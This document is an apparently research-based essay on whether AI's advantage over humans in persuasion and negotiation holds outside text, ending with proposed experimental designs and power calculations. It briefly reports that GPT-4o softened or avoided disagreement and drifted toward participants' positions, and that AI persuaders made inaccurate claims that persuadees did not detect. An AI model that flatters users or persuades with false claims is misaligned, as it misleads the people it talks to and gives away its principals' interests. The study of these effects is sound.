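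People can rate an AI's replies above a human's even when both are truthfully labelled. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between a human reply and one from GPT-4o. In the first three of their four studies, people chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies higher, by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when research assistants had written the human replies, and by about 0.2 points when the writers were trained crisis responders and others picked for their empathy.

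Good human writers therefore nearly closed the gap. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an earlier experiment in which replies truthfully labelled as human or AI made people feel equally heard. People in these studies were reading messages and nobody had to concede anything, so the results don't show whether a negotiator who feels understood will lower the price.

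### Skill and being known as human

A person could do better than an AI because of what she says and how she says it, or because the other side knows she is human. The first is skill, and the second is an advantage of identity. An experimenter can separate them by varying who does the talking and who people think is doing it. With invented figures for attitude change, in percentage points, the results might look like this:

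| Who talks | People believe it is a person | People believe it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 8 | 4 |
| An AI | 14 | 10 |

In either column, the AI is more skilled by 6 points. In either row, being thought human is worth 4 points. When both are open about what they are, the person scores 8 and the AI scores 10, so the AI leads by only 2 points. If being thought human were worth 7 points instead, the AI would score 7 when people knew what it was, and the person would win by 1 point without being any more skilled.

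De Melo and colleagues' experiment with angry faces and Rubin and colleagues' experiment with replies tested the effect of identity alone, because they changed only whether people believed they were dealing with a human or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues' typed contest mostly tested skill, since nobody told the persuadees which persuaders were AI. Human debt collectors benefited from both identity and skill, because borrowers could hear that the AI caller was a machine and human callers could offer more time to pay.

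People can lose an advantage that comes from being human more easily than one that comes from skill. A machine that passes for a person can gain the same advantage, and Rubin and colleagues' participants gave less credit even to supposedly human replies if they suspected AI had helped. Meeting in person protects the advantage better than a telephone call does, because nobody doubts that the person across the table is human, though they may still wonder whether an AI wrote that person's arguments.

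### Avatars that talk in real time

*Whale You Go Green?* (2026) reports an experiment on sustainable choices with 576 Americans. Some had a live spoken conversation with one of four AI characters: a beluga whale, an ordinary-looking human, and likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. Others typed to a chatbot or had no conversation.

Right afterwards, people who had talked to any of the four characters made more sustainable choices in an on-screen task than people who had used the chatbot or had no conversation. The four characters did about equally well. The whale's success suggests that a human face isn't essential, although the groups, at roughly 96 people each, may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

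This is some evidence that AI can become more persuasive when it uses more than text. But the characters had both a voice and a face, while the chatbot had neither, so the experiment can't show whether the voice, the face or both helped. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* argues that researchers still need to test the effect of adding a visible body to a voice. The whale experiment also had no human persuader, so it can't show whether people would have done better than the characters.

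No published contest appears to have tested an AI avatar or robot against expert human persuaders or negotiators in person.

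## What the text results predict for speech and for meetings in person

No published contest has set people against a recent language model in spoken persuasion or bargaining, so predictions have to rely on contests that differ in some way. The table lists the main ones. In some, people and AI competed directly, and in others they did the same job with different customers or people to persuade.

| Contest | Channel | Task | Kind of AI | Did people know it was AI? | What decided the result | Who did better |
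|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Debater and Natarajan, 2019 | In person | Debate | Search and templates, with a synthetic voice | Yes | Audience votes | The person |
| Luo and colleagues, unannounced | Telephone | Selling loans | Chatbot making structured calls | No | Purchases | Level with proficient workers |
| Luo and colleagues, announced at the start | Telephone | Selling loans | The same chatbot | Yes | Purchases | People |
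| Choi and colleagues | Telephone | Collecting debts | Scripted replies | Yes, from its voice | Payments | People |
| Cicero, 2022 league | Text | Diplomacy | Planner with a small language model | No | Game score | AI |
| Cicero, 2024 study | Text | Diplomacy | The same | Yes | Game score | AI |
| Belluzzo and colleagues | Text | Debate | Large language model from 2024 | No | Raters' verdicts | About level |
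| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | Text | Changing opinions | Six large language models | No | Change in persuadees' ratings | AI |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, charity | Text | Raising donations | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Money given | AI |

In the table, people's clear wins were all in speech and AI's were all by text. Speech may be the reason, though Project Debater won one of its smaller spoken matches in 2018. But the AI systems that spoke were also all older designs that relied on scripts or templates, while the text systems used language models. Project Debater scored below human experts even when people read its opening speeches, so speech can't explain all of its weakness.

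Disclosure also mostly changed with the channel. People knew they were dealing with a machine in all three human wins, but hadn't been told so in AI's two wins at persuasion. In the table, only Luo and colleagues' sales calls varied disclosure while keeping the channel and the AI the same, and the machine sold far less when it introduced itself as a machine. Cicero won at Diplomacy with and without disclosure, but in separate studies, and good moves on the board could make up for distrust.

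The closest experiment to a spoken contest with a modern AI is Jabarian and Henkel's study of job interviews, in which AI interviewers did at least as well as human ones. This suggests a modern AI can do skilled work by voice, although an interviewer doesn't have to change anyone's mind or win a concession.

These results can't show how much the channel matters. It is better to ask why AI won by text and whether the same reason would apply in speech.

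### Fourteen minutes of typing and fourteen of talking

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI won mainly through throughput. Their policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, in which the two kinds of persuader wrote very different amounts:

- coached debaters: 60 words × 4.7 turns ≈ 280 words
- AI: 294 words × 6.5 turns ≈ 1,910 words

AI wrote nearly seven times as much as human debaters. It could do this because the person being persuaded only had to read its messages, and people read much faster than a debater can compose and type.

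Frantzi and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o gives an idea of how much anyone can say aloud. The conversations averaged 1,310 words in 10.37 minutes. The paper does not specify whether this includes both speakers, but it almost certainly does. The 57 transcripts that the researchers sampled for coding by hand averaged about 1,350 words, and one speaker would have had to talk for most of the conversation to say 1,310. At the same pace, a 14-minute conversation would go like this:

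- words per minute: 1,310 ÷ 10.37 ≈ 126
- words in 14 minutes: 126 × 14 ≈ 1,760
- words for each side, if they share the time equally: about 880

A human persuader would say about three times as many words as the coached debaters typed, while an AI would say less than half of what it wrote. The AI would need 15 uninterrupted minutes to say all 1,910 words at this pace, which is longer than the whole conversation.

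If the AI spoke for two thirds of the conversation, it would deliver about 1,180 words, a third more than a person who spoke for half of it. A synthetic voice can also talk faster than most people, but a listener can interrupt and can only follow speech up to a certain speed. Under any of these assumptions, the AI's lead in word count would be far smaller than it was by text.

An AI could recover some of that lead by writing as well as speaking. If it emails ten pages of evidence before a call, it can tell the other side more than speech alone would allow. A person could send ten pages too, but would need far longer to write them. The calculation therefore applies only to what the two sides say in the conversation.

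### Would equal volume mean a tie?

AI tied with the coached debaters only when it had to write at a human pace. Speech would also hold AI to a human pace, but the tie may not carry over because both sides would have more words. The constrained AI wrote about 360 words per conversation, assuming the median of seven turns in the paper's first version. In speech it would have 880, and the debaters would have three times as many as they had when they tied. Nobody has tested either side with that many words.

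Volume also matters less than what it contains. Dividing the number of fact-checkable claims by the number of words gives these rough figures:

| Persuader | Claims per conversation | Words per conversation | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 4.6 | 280 | 1.6 |
| Unconstrained AI | 37 | 1,910 | 1.9 |
| Constrained AI | 12 | 360 | 3.4 |

The debaters' 4.6 is itself an estimate. Constrained AI's figure would be higher if its conversations had fewer than seven turns.

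AI made only slightly more claims per 100 words than the debaters when it had plenty of room, but about twice as many when it had to be brief. In 880 spoken words, it might therefore make 17 claims if it talked as it normally writes, or 30 if it talked as it writes under a word limit. The debaters would make about 14 at their written rate.

Elite debaters might not keep up that rate aloud. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. Students who spoke used significantly more words than those who typed, and repeated more words and phrases. If elite debaters do the same, their extra words will contain fewer claims than the calculation assumes. But Jain and Wang found that students covered a wider range of ideas when they spoke, and argue that the repetition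 helped them keep track of their thoughts. The students who spoke may have used more words for each point without making fewer points.

### A rough forecast

The number of claims doesn't fully explain the text results. Constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have contributed something the count doesn't measure, such as choosing the one fact that answered a persuadee's objection. Or the AI may have put so many facts into 51 words that each had less effect, in which case the tie reflects the AI's clumsy writing rather than a human talent.

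Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how people and AI would compare if they made the same number of claims. People were 0.9 percentage points behind AI when the estimate excluded constrained AI, and 1.4 points ahead when it was included (confidence interval −0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference is statistically significant, so people may have no advantage over AI in this comparison.

Suppose it does exist and is worth 1.4 points. Unconstrained AI made about eight times as many claims as the coached debaters, which is three doublings, and led by 4.1 points. The extra claims must then have been worth 4.1 + 1.4 = 5.5 points, or about 1.8 for each doubling. That gives a simple formula:

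AI's lead = 1.8 × number of doublings − 1.4

Applying the text results to a 14-minute spoken conversation gives the predictions below. In the cases with 7 human claims, people make half as many claims per 100 words in speech as in text.

| Claims by the person | Claims by the AI | Doublings | AI's predicted lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 17 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| 14 | 30 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 17 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
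| 7 | 30 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

AI's lead is smaller than 4.1 points in all four cases, but people come out ahead in only one, by less than a point. If the human bonus is zero, AI leads in all four, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. The text results therefore give fairly good reason to expect AI's lead to shrink in speech, but little reason to expect people to do better than AI.

The formula assumes that claims cause persuasion, which the experiments did not prove, and that people would benefit from additional claims as much as AI does. The debaters averaged fewer than five claims, so how persuasive they would be with 14 is a guess. They may have had many more facts but no time to type them, or they may have already used their best ones.

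It also assumes that a claim has the same effect on a listener as on a reader. An AI that made 30 claims in its seven minutes of speaking time would make one every 14 seconds, and a listener who missed a figure could not scroll back to it. Chaiken and Eagly found that difficult messages persuaded people more in writing than on tape. An AI that packed its speech with facts might therefore gain less from them than the table suggests. If it slowed down and repeated itself, it would be easier to follow but would have time for fewer claims.

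The audio group in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* can't settle this, because participants had a transcript on the screen. Frantzi and colleagues' participants had no transcript, and GPT-4o still changed their opinions, so people can absorb some of what an AI tells them aloud.

### Rapport, standing and empathy

Hackenburg and colleagues don't claim that their result holds outside text. In the revised paper, they write that spoken and face-to-face conversation differ from text in many ways besides speed. They think rapport, the persuader's standing and "embodied empathy" may matter more in settings such as courtrooms and negotiations, but that this could make people either more or less persuasive. In the June version, they mentioned rapport and empathy but not standing.

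In support, they cite Schroeder, Kardas and Epley's work on voices, Rubin and colleagues' on empathy, and Curhan and Pentland's on the first minutes of a negotiation. None of these studies compares people with AI in speech, and none shows that speaking or meeting in person makes people more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues then qualify the idea with two other results. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video had a small advantage over text, and Santoro and colleagues found that careful listening did not increase persuasion. These are good reasons to doubt that warmth alone will keep human persuaders competitive with AI. But neither experiment tested a two-way conversation in more than one channel, and neither varied the persuader's standing, which a trusted lawyer relies on when telling a client to settle.

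Any benefit of voice or video might also go to both sides. If people become slightly more persuasive when others can see them, an AI with a convincing face may too. The gap would narrow only if humans benefited more than the AI.

Persuadees rated the constrained AI 7.5 points higher than the unconstrained AI on seeming human but 6.8 points lower on making them feel understood. An AI that gives short spoken answers might likewise seem more human but less attentive. A human persuader would then have less of an advantage from being human, at least if nobody revealed which was which, but would seem more understanding by comparison. However, the constraint also made persuadees wait a minute and a half for each reply, and they would not have to wait that long for an AI on the telephone.

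A typed contest may be a poor guide to skill in another channel, as with the canvassers who lost to AI at fundraising. Their company's team had raised an average of about £36.50 from each of 22,583 donors for Save the Children. In the experiment, they competed in a chat window for part of a £1 bonus. They may be much better at their usual work than at fundraising by text, but nobody has tested an AI at that work, so we can't tell from their record who would win.

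### From changing minds to making deals

Predicting a spoken negotiation from these results requires several further assumptions.

The prediction that speech will reduce AI's lead in bargaining assumes that AI has a lead in text. It clearly has one in persuasion, but Chen and Huang found that AI and people mostly bargained about equally well, and Cicero seems to have won at Diplomacy more through its strategy than its messages. If the two sides are equal in text, taking away AI's throughput could leave people ahead, but only if throughput was helping AI.

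An AI's ability to produce many words quickly probably matters little in a simple price negotiation. Greenberg and Petrie's pairs settled on a price in typed chat with an average of 43 words between them, about a seventh of what AI puts in one persuasive message. An AI that can write 1,910 words doesn't need them there, and saying more gives it more chances to reveal its limit. That ability is more likely to matter in a contract with many terms, where each side has to explain what it needs and why.

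The transfer also assumes that bargaining depends on the same kinds of claim. Hackenburg and colleagues counted statements that someone could check on the web. A seller's most important statements are often about her own position, for example that she won't go below £95 or that someone else is coming to buy at noon. The buyer usually can't check these, and hearing ten of them is no more convincing than hearing one. Whether he believes her may depend on her reputation, or on what he thinks she will do if he refuses.

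The buyer also has to be as open to argument as a persuadee in an experiment. The persuadees lost nothing by changing their minds about the pension age, whereas a buyer who accepts the seller's case pays more. AI's lead was largest among people who disagreed with it at the start, but this may not carry over to buyers, who have a financial interest in resisting.

For the text results to carry over, commitments also have to work the same way. In the typed fundraising conversations, persuadees who didn't know they were talking to an AI rated it 15 points higher than canvassers for getting them to make concrete plans to give, and 12.6 points higher for building up their commitment. Choi and colleagues' borrowers, who knew they were dealing with an AI, were more likely to break a promise to it than one to a person. A negotiator needs the other side to deliver the goods or pay the bill afterwards,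 so results from undisclosed AI may overstate what a disclosed AI negotiator would achieve.

Then the AI has to stay firm. In a study by Frantzi and colleagues, 63% of the 452 participants who talked to GPT-4o said it had supported their view, and only 18% said it had opposed it. Some did share its position, but the AI also softened or avoided disagreement in most conversations. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, its wording also moved closer to the participant's in later turns, although the measurements for those turns were uncertain.

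An AI loses nothing by agreeing with someone about feminism, and it can still change her mind. But if it drifts towards the other side's position in a negotiation, it gives away its owner's money. Firmer instructions might prevent this, since Frantzi and colleagues told GPT-4o to hold its position only "if tenable". Still, a good result in a spoken discussion isn't evidence that the same AI would hold out for a price.

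Speech may even put people at a disadvantage they don't have by text. Frantzi and colleagues' system transcribed everything the participant said for GPT-4o. An AI negotiator built the same way could consult an exact record of every offer, while the person would have to rely on memory or notes. This would matter little in a two-minute sale, but in a long negotiation over salary, leave, insurance and a start date, it could matter more than the loss of throughput, so people would do better to ask for the terms in writing.

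Using debate results to predict negotiations also means assuming that arguments which impress a judge win concessions from an opponent. The San Francisco audience could side with Natarajan without giving anything up. An opponent in a negotiation may admire an argument and still refuse, because agreeing would mean a loss for him. Natarajan's win is therefore weak evidence of how he would have done negotiating with the machine over the preschool budget.

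The forecast for meetings in person also has to allow for how well the parties know each other. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, but people who travel to meet each other have often done business together for years and expect to do more. A supplier may give better terms to a buyer who has always paid him on time than he would give to an AI. But he would also know her payment record if she wrote to him, so if she gets a better deal than the AI, meeting in person may not be the reason.

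## What a fair test would have to measure

To find out whether people gain on AI outside text, a researcher has to measure the difference between them in one channel and compare it with the same difference in another. For each channel:

gap = human result − AI result

By text, elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points and AI by about 12.9, so the gap was −4.6. The effect of moving to speech is then:

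change in the gap = gap in speech − gap in text

Suppose that in speech people moved opinions by 9 points and AI by 11. The gap (people minus AI) would be −2 points, a change of +2.6 from −4.6. AI would have lost more than half its lead but would still be ahead.

### Nine groups

The simplest design combines each kind of persuader with each channel and assigns persuadees to the groups at random.

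| | Text | Voice | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | types | talks by telephone | talks on camera |
| AI persuader | types | talks in a synthetic voice | talks with an animated face |
| Control | neutral chat | neutral call | neutral video call |

If AI's lead falls from 4.6 points to 2, people may have become more persuasive or AI less so. Only a comparison with a control group that has a neutral conversation in the same channel can show which. The control groups don't change the size of the lead, because the same figure is subtracted from both the human and the AI results. Each channel needs its own control group because talking aloud to anyone for a quarter of an hour might affect how people answer the questions afterwards.

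The same human persuaders should work in all three channels, in random order and on the same issues. Otherwise a better result by telephone might only mean that the telephone group had better persuaders.

Random assignment is also easy to spoil in a live experiment. In Frantzi and colleagues' spoken study, 92 people opened the program for talking to AI but never had a conversation. If only the voice group loses people this way, those who remain may differ from the people who typed. Everyone, including those who will end up typing, should therefore test a microphone and camera before the software assigns them to a group.

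Human persuaders aren't always available, either. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the software moved people to the AI group if it found no human partner within three minutes. Of the 141 people in the AI group, 66 had been moved there this way. People who take part at quiet times of day may differ from the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues reduced the problem by opening their experiment only during set four-hour periods, when the human persuaders were logged in. A stricter test would assign a persuadee only when both a human persuader and an AI are ready to talk.

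A bargaining version could use the same human and AI groups. It would not need the neutral conversations, because the experimenter sets each side's limit and can calculate the surplus directly.

### A person who speaks an AI's words

When an AI negotiates worse by voice than by text, its arguments may have been weaker or its voice may have put people off. A researcher can separate these two causes by having a person speak the AI's words.

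Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, call this combination an "echoborg". It relies on speech shadowing, in which someone repeats words aloud almost as soon as she hears them. The shadower sat facing the participant and spoke only the words she heard through a hidden earpiece. In the next room, a researcher listened through a concealed microphone, typed the participant's words into a chatbot and read its replies to the shadower.

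The idea came from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the 1970s had people speak words supplied by someone else. In one of his tests, teachers interviewed 11- and 12-year-old children who were repeating Milgram's answers, and none of the teachers noticed.

Corti and Gillespie's third experiment is the most useful model for a persuasion contest. They told 41 people to expect a ten-minute conversation with another participant and did not mention chatbots. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who read the replies on a screen said they felt they had been dealing with a computer, compared with three of the 20 who heard the same kind of replies from a person in the room.

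The woman's presence hid the chatbot, but the conversation still didn't seem normal. Fifteen of the 20 people suspected that she was acting or following a script. People rated their comfort at 3.4 out of 10 with her and 5.5 with the screen. The chatbots of the time often failed to follow a conversation, which is more awkward when a person is sitting opposite. A current language model would make far more sense, so these ratings probably don't apply to one.

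Delay is a bigger obstacle. In the trials that Corti and Gillespie timed, replies took about four to six seconds on average, mostly because someone had to type and read aloud. Speech recognition could now replace the typist, but some delay would remain. Human persuaders should therefore use the relay too, with a second person speaking their words, so that they and the AI have the same pauses and the same speaker.

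The relay can also run the other way, with a synthetic voice speaking a human persuader's words. Together these arrangements give four combinations. The figures here are invented changes in attitude, in percentage points:

| Whose words | Spoken by a person | Spoken by a synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| A human persuader's | 9 | 7 |
| An AI's | 12 | 10 |

An ordinary voice contest would compare only the human persuader speaking in a human voice, who scored 9, with AI speaking in a synthetic voice, which scored 10, and find AI slightly ahead. The full table would show that using AI's words instead of the human persuader's added 3 points, and that using a human voice instead of a synthetic one added 2. The next generation of synthetic voices could eliminate that 2-point difference.

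*The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) extends the scheme to six combinations by pairing a human or artificial source of words with a human, virtual or mechanical body. An experimenter could use the extended scheme to test an AI's arguments when delivered by a robot, an animated face and a person in turn.

The separation isn't perfect. Shadowers tend to copy the stress and accent of the voice in their ear, so some of the source's delivery comes through with the words. A human persuader who speaks through someone else also loses gestures and eye contact, which may be among her strengths. The researcher would therefore still have to run a direct contest, and could use the relay to explain its result.

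### Who knows that it is an AI

Blinding, which means keeping participants from knowing which group they are in, is easiest by text. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, human and AI persuaders were both called "an advisor". But people can still guess. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AIs chatted by text in small groups, and the people were generally good at telling which was which, though they mistook some AIs for humans.

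AI is easier to detect by voice. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 397 people to listen to recorded conversations and decide whether one of the speakers was a person. Listeners judged the nine AI systems to be human in 7% to 31% of cases, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese.

Li and colleagues also had synthetic voices read scripts based on human conversations or written by GPT-4o. Listeners judged these recordings to be human less often than recordings of real people but more often than those of most live AI systems, so they must have been responding to how the systems conversed as well as how they sounded. However, the listeners were looking for machines, and the recordings typically lasted under a minute. Someone absorbed in a real negotiation might be less suspicious, or might notice more in the extra time.

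Video adds further clues. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), researchers put people on video calls with an AI that had a face, without telling them beforehand that it was AI. Some never realised. One person realised within a minute and remarked that it never moved, and another noticed that it kept repeating her phrasing. In person, blinding is impossible without a relay, since anyone can see whether the other party is a robot.

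The change in the gap is supposed to measure the channel's effect. If persuadees recognise AI by telephone but not by text, the change also includes the effect of knowing that the persuader is an AI. Excluding everyone who guessed correctly would not solve the problem, because a persuader who argues badly may seem less human, which would leave the people who had met better persuaders.

The best remedy is to run each channel in two versions, one with a neutral label and one in which everyone learns at the start whether they are talking to an AI or a person. In the open version, participants know the same thing in every channel, so a researcher who can run only one version should choose it. The neutral version comes closer to measuring skill alone, at least by text. Participants in that version should also say whom they thought they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask, because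 most of their persuadees had several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. Asking after the last conversation would avoid that problem.

### Changing a mind and getting a signature

Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes because that is cheap. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that the persuader who changed the most minds also got the most people to act, so measuring attitudes alone may not be enough.

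In one study, AI talked to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. Participants could then sign on a separate page, and counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and finished the process. Compared with a neutral conversation, persuasion raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

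The conversations that increased support for the petition most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

Those correlations rest on very few data points. By a standard approximation, the 95% range for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and for the second from −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The results for particular strategies are stronger evidence. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, at 16.2 points. An AI that could choose among all the strategies did best at getting signatures,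 at 23.7 points.

Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. A persuader can therefore change many attitudes but gain few signatures, or the reverse.

The forecast is that speech will shrink AI's lead by limiting how many facts it can deliver, but that limit might barely affect AI's ability to collect signatures or donations if facts do little to make people act. An experiment that measured only attitudes could therefore find that speech had nearly closed the gap when AI was still well ahead at getting people to act.

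### Scoring a negotiation

In a bargaining contest, the researcher should give every negotiator the same limits and record individual surplus, joint surplus and the share of negotiations that end without a deal. A negotiation that fails when a deal was possible should count as zero surplus. The contest should also include some negotiations in which no deal is possible. The researcher should calculate surplus from the true value of the goods, not from what a deceived buyer believes they are worth.

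A fair test would also have to measure whether people keep the agreements they make. In Choi and colleagues' study, borrowers broke more of the promises they made to a machine than of those they made to a person. An experiment could test this by having the buyer send the money himself the next day, bound only by his promise.

How people feel afterwards deserves a score of its own. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, call this subjective value, meaning the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation. They asked 103 students, members of the public and practitioners what mattered to them when they negotiated, and sorted the answers into 20 categories. Negotiation theorists then grouped these into feelings about four things:

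- the terms of the deal
- oneself, for example whether one lost face
- the process, such as whether it was fair
- the relationship with the other party

Curhan and colleagues turned the results into a questionnaire. They argue that people usually have to judge their success by their feelings about the negotiation, because a buyer rarely learns how low the seller would have gone. These feelings can be misleading, since negotiators who set themselves higher targets tend to get better terms but be less satisfied with them.

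Feeling good about one negotiation can improve the results of a later one. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better about the first round did better in the second, individually and jointly, even after allowing for what they had earned in the first. Their feelings, but not their earnings, also predicted whether they wanted to deal with the same person again. In a contest with AI, the other party should fill in a questionnaire about how the negotiation felt, since that person decides whether to come back.

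### Truth and time

A persuader can win by saying false things. In their typed contest, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people being persuaded whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relationship to the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). The researcher therefore has to check the claims. For spoken conversations, the transcript has to be checked against the recording first, because a program that transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" will make a true claim look false.

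A test can also use questions with known answers and check whether people end up better informed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, some advisers gave helpful advice and others gave a mixture of good and bad. This lets a researcher distinguish a persuader who leads people to the right answer from one whom people follow whether or not the advice is right.

The timing of a follow-up survey matters too. Five to ten months after AI and humans had tried to persuade people, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed those people again and found that AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Any effect of the channel on so small a lead would be nearly impossible to detect, so a survey after about a month would have a better chance of finding one. For a negotiation, it would be more useful to check whether the deal still stands and whether the parties have dealt with each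 other again.

### How many conversations it takes

The text contest gives a good idea of the sample needed. AI's lead over elite debaters was 4.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 points either way. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, was therefore:

1.5 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.77

Now suppose a researcher repeats the whole comparison by voice, with equally precise results. Chance affects both gaps, so the change between them is less certain than either:

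√(0.77² + 0.77²) ≈ 1.08

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, which is called 80% power. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors:

2.8 × 1.08 ≈ 3.0

So even two experiments of that size would reliably detect only changes of about 3 points or more. If AI's lead halved, from 4.6 points to 2.3, the researchers would miss the change about 43% of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

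| Data in each channel | Standard error of the gap | Standard error of the change | Smallest change with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the text contest | 0.77 | 1.08 | 3.0 |
| Twice as much | 0.54 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Four times as much | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.5 |

The 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations. If four times as many were needed in every channel, each debater would hold about 74 per channel, or about 17 hours of talking at 14 minutes a conversation. That is a lot to ask of a champion debater, but not impossible. By comparison, the audio group in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* had 24 people.

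More conversations with the same debaters would help only if the debaters are about equally good. They nearly were by text, where Hackenburg and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.7 points between persuaders, which adds almost nothing to the error. People may differ more when they speak. If the standard deviation were 3 points, sampling 56 debaters would by itself add an error of 3 ÷ √56 ≈ 0.4 points, and the researcher would need to recruit more debaters to reduce it.

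Testing for a human edge in speech requires only one channel, so it takes less data if the edge is large. An experiment the size of the text contest could detect an edge of about 2.1 points. Detecting an edge of 0.9 points, the largest human edge in the rough forecast from claim counts, would take nearly six times the data.

The effect of speech may be easier to detect in donations than in attitudes. AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 points of the bonus, plus or minus 3.4. The same calculation gives 6.9 points as the smallest detectable change, slightly less than half the lead. If speech halved that lead, two experiments of that size would have about an 85% chance of detecting the change, compared with 57% for attitudes.

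A test of bargaining over a price could be smaller still. In the spoken house sales that Heddaya and colleagues studied, prices had a standard deviation of $3,100 in a range of $10,000, or 31% of the surplus. If every group varied that much, 300 negotiations in each of four groups (people and AI, by text and by voice) would be enough to detect a change of 10 percentage points in the share of the surplus, which is £2 in the bicycle sale.

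### Choosing the people

A bargaining contest between people and AI should include professional negotiators. Job titles are a poor guide to skill, so a sensible way to choose them would be to hold a tournament first, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with ordinary people. Their tournament was held by text, but a spoken contest should select people by how well they negotiate aloud. Otherwise it may leave out those who would benefit most from speaking.

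Both sides should get the same facts and limits, and the people should have time to study them. They should also be free to take notes, since an AI can keep an exact record.

Relationships are harder to include because an AI has no ten-year history with a supplier. An experiment could build a history by having each persuadee deal with the same person or the same AI once a week for a month, with the AI given a record of earlier conversations. If human persuaders gain more from familiarity than AI does, their results should improve relative to the AI's from week to week, and the researcher could see whether this happens faster in spoken conversations than in written ones. Comparing real colleagues with strangers would be more lifelike, but people who already know each other differ from strangers in many other ways.

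The stakes should be high enough that participants care about avoiding a bad deal. Paying them their surplus in pounds would do this on a small scale. For larger sums, researchers will probably need a business's help. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a field trial that randomly matched real customers with a specially trained sales AI, a general-purpose AI or a human sales associate. Such trials involve real purchases, but they measure sales better than surplus because the company sets the prices and knows little about what each customer would have paid.

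### Choosing the voice

AI might do worse by telephone only because the telephone version is a weaker AI. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of customer-service tasks, GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks by text. The best voice system completed 51% with clean audio and 38% with background noise, varied accents and more natural turn-taking. But GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, completed only 54% by text. Most of the drop with clean audio may therefore come from the loss of that reasoning rather than from speech itself.

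The weakness can affect skills a negotiator needs. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) compares text models with full-duplex speech models in the same scenarios. On one task, the text models asked their partner a question in 68% to 90% of runs, while the speech models did so in 16% to 39%. A negotiator who doesn't ask won't learn that the buyer can wait until Sunday. The text models were small, so size doesn't explain why the speech models did worse.

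To isolate the effect of the channel, the researcher should use the same language model throughout and add speech recognition and a synthetic voice for the calls, as Frantzi and colleagues did. But a model that reasons for several seconds before each answer will leave long silences, which the other side may take for reluctance. A faster model would sound more natural but might bargain worse. *DuplexWorld* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which no voice system was good at both completing tasks and holding a conversation.

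It would therefore be worth testing two AIs by voice: the model from the text groups, to show how speech affects a given AI's performance, and the best voice system available at the time, to show what a person is likely to face on the telephone. The researcher should also record every delay and add pauses of different lengths at random in some calls, to measure how much they worsen the AI's results.

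### Which result would support which claim

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that people and AI are equal. Before collecting data, the researcher should say how small a gap would count as a tie, for example less than 1 point either way, and claim a tie only if the whole confidence interval falls within that range.

| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| People's effect, measured against the control, is larger in speech than by text, and so is AI's by the same amount | People do better in speech, but no better against AI |
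| The gap is clearly smaller in speech, and AI is still ahead | AI's lead shrinks in speech |
| The whole interval for the gap in speech lies within 1 point of zero | People and AI are about equal in speech |
| The gap in speech is clearly above zero | People have an edge on that task in that channel |
| People lead only when persuadees know which side is AI | The edge comes from being known as human |
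| AI loses in a synthetic voice but not when a person speaks its words | The edge comes from delivery, and better voices could remove it |
| People lead in speech against the voice system but not against the text model with a voice added | The edge is over that product, not over AI in speech |
| People lead on attitudes but not on signatures or donations | People have an edge at changing opinions, not at getting people to act |
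| People get a larger surplus per deal but no more over all negotiations | People get better terms but lose more deals |
| People and AI get the same surplus, but the other side keeps more of its promises to people | People have an edge once the deal is signed |
| The interval for the change runs from −1 to 4 | None, because the experiment was too small |
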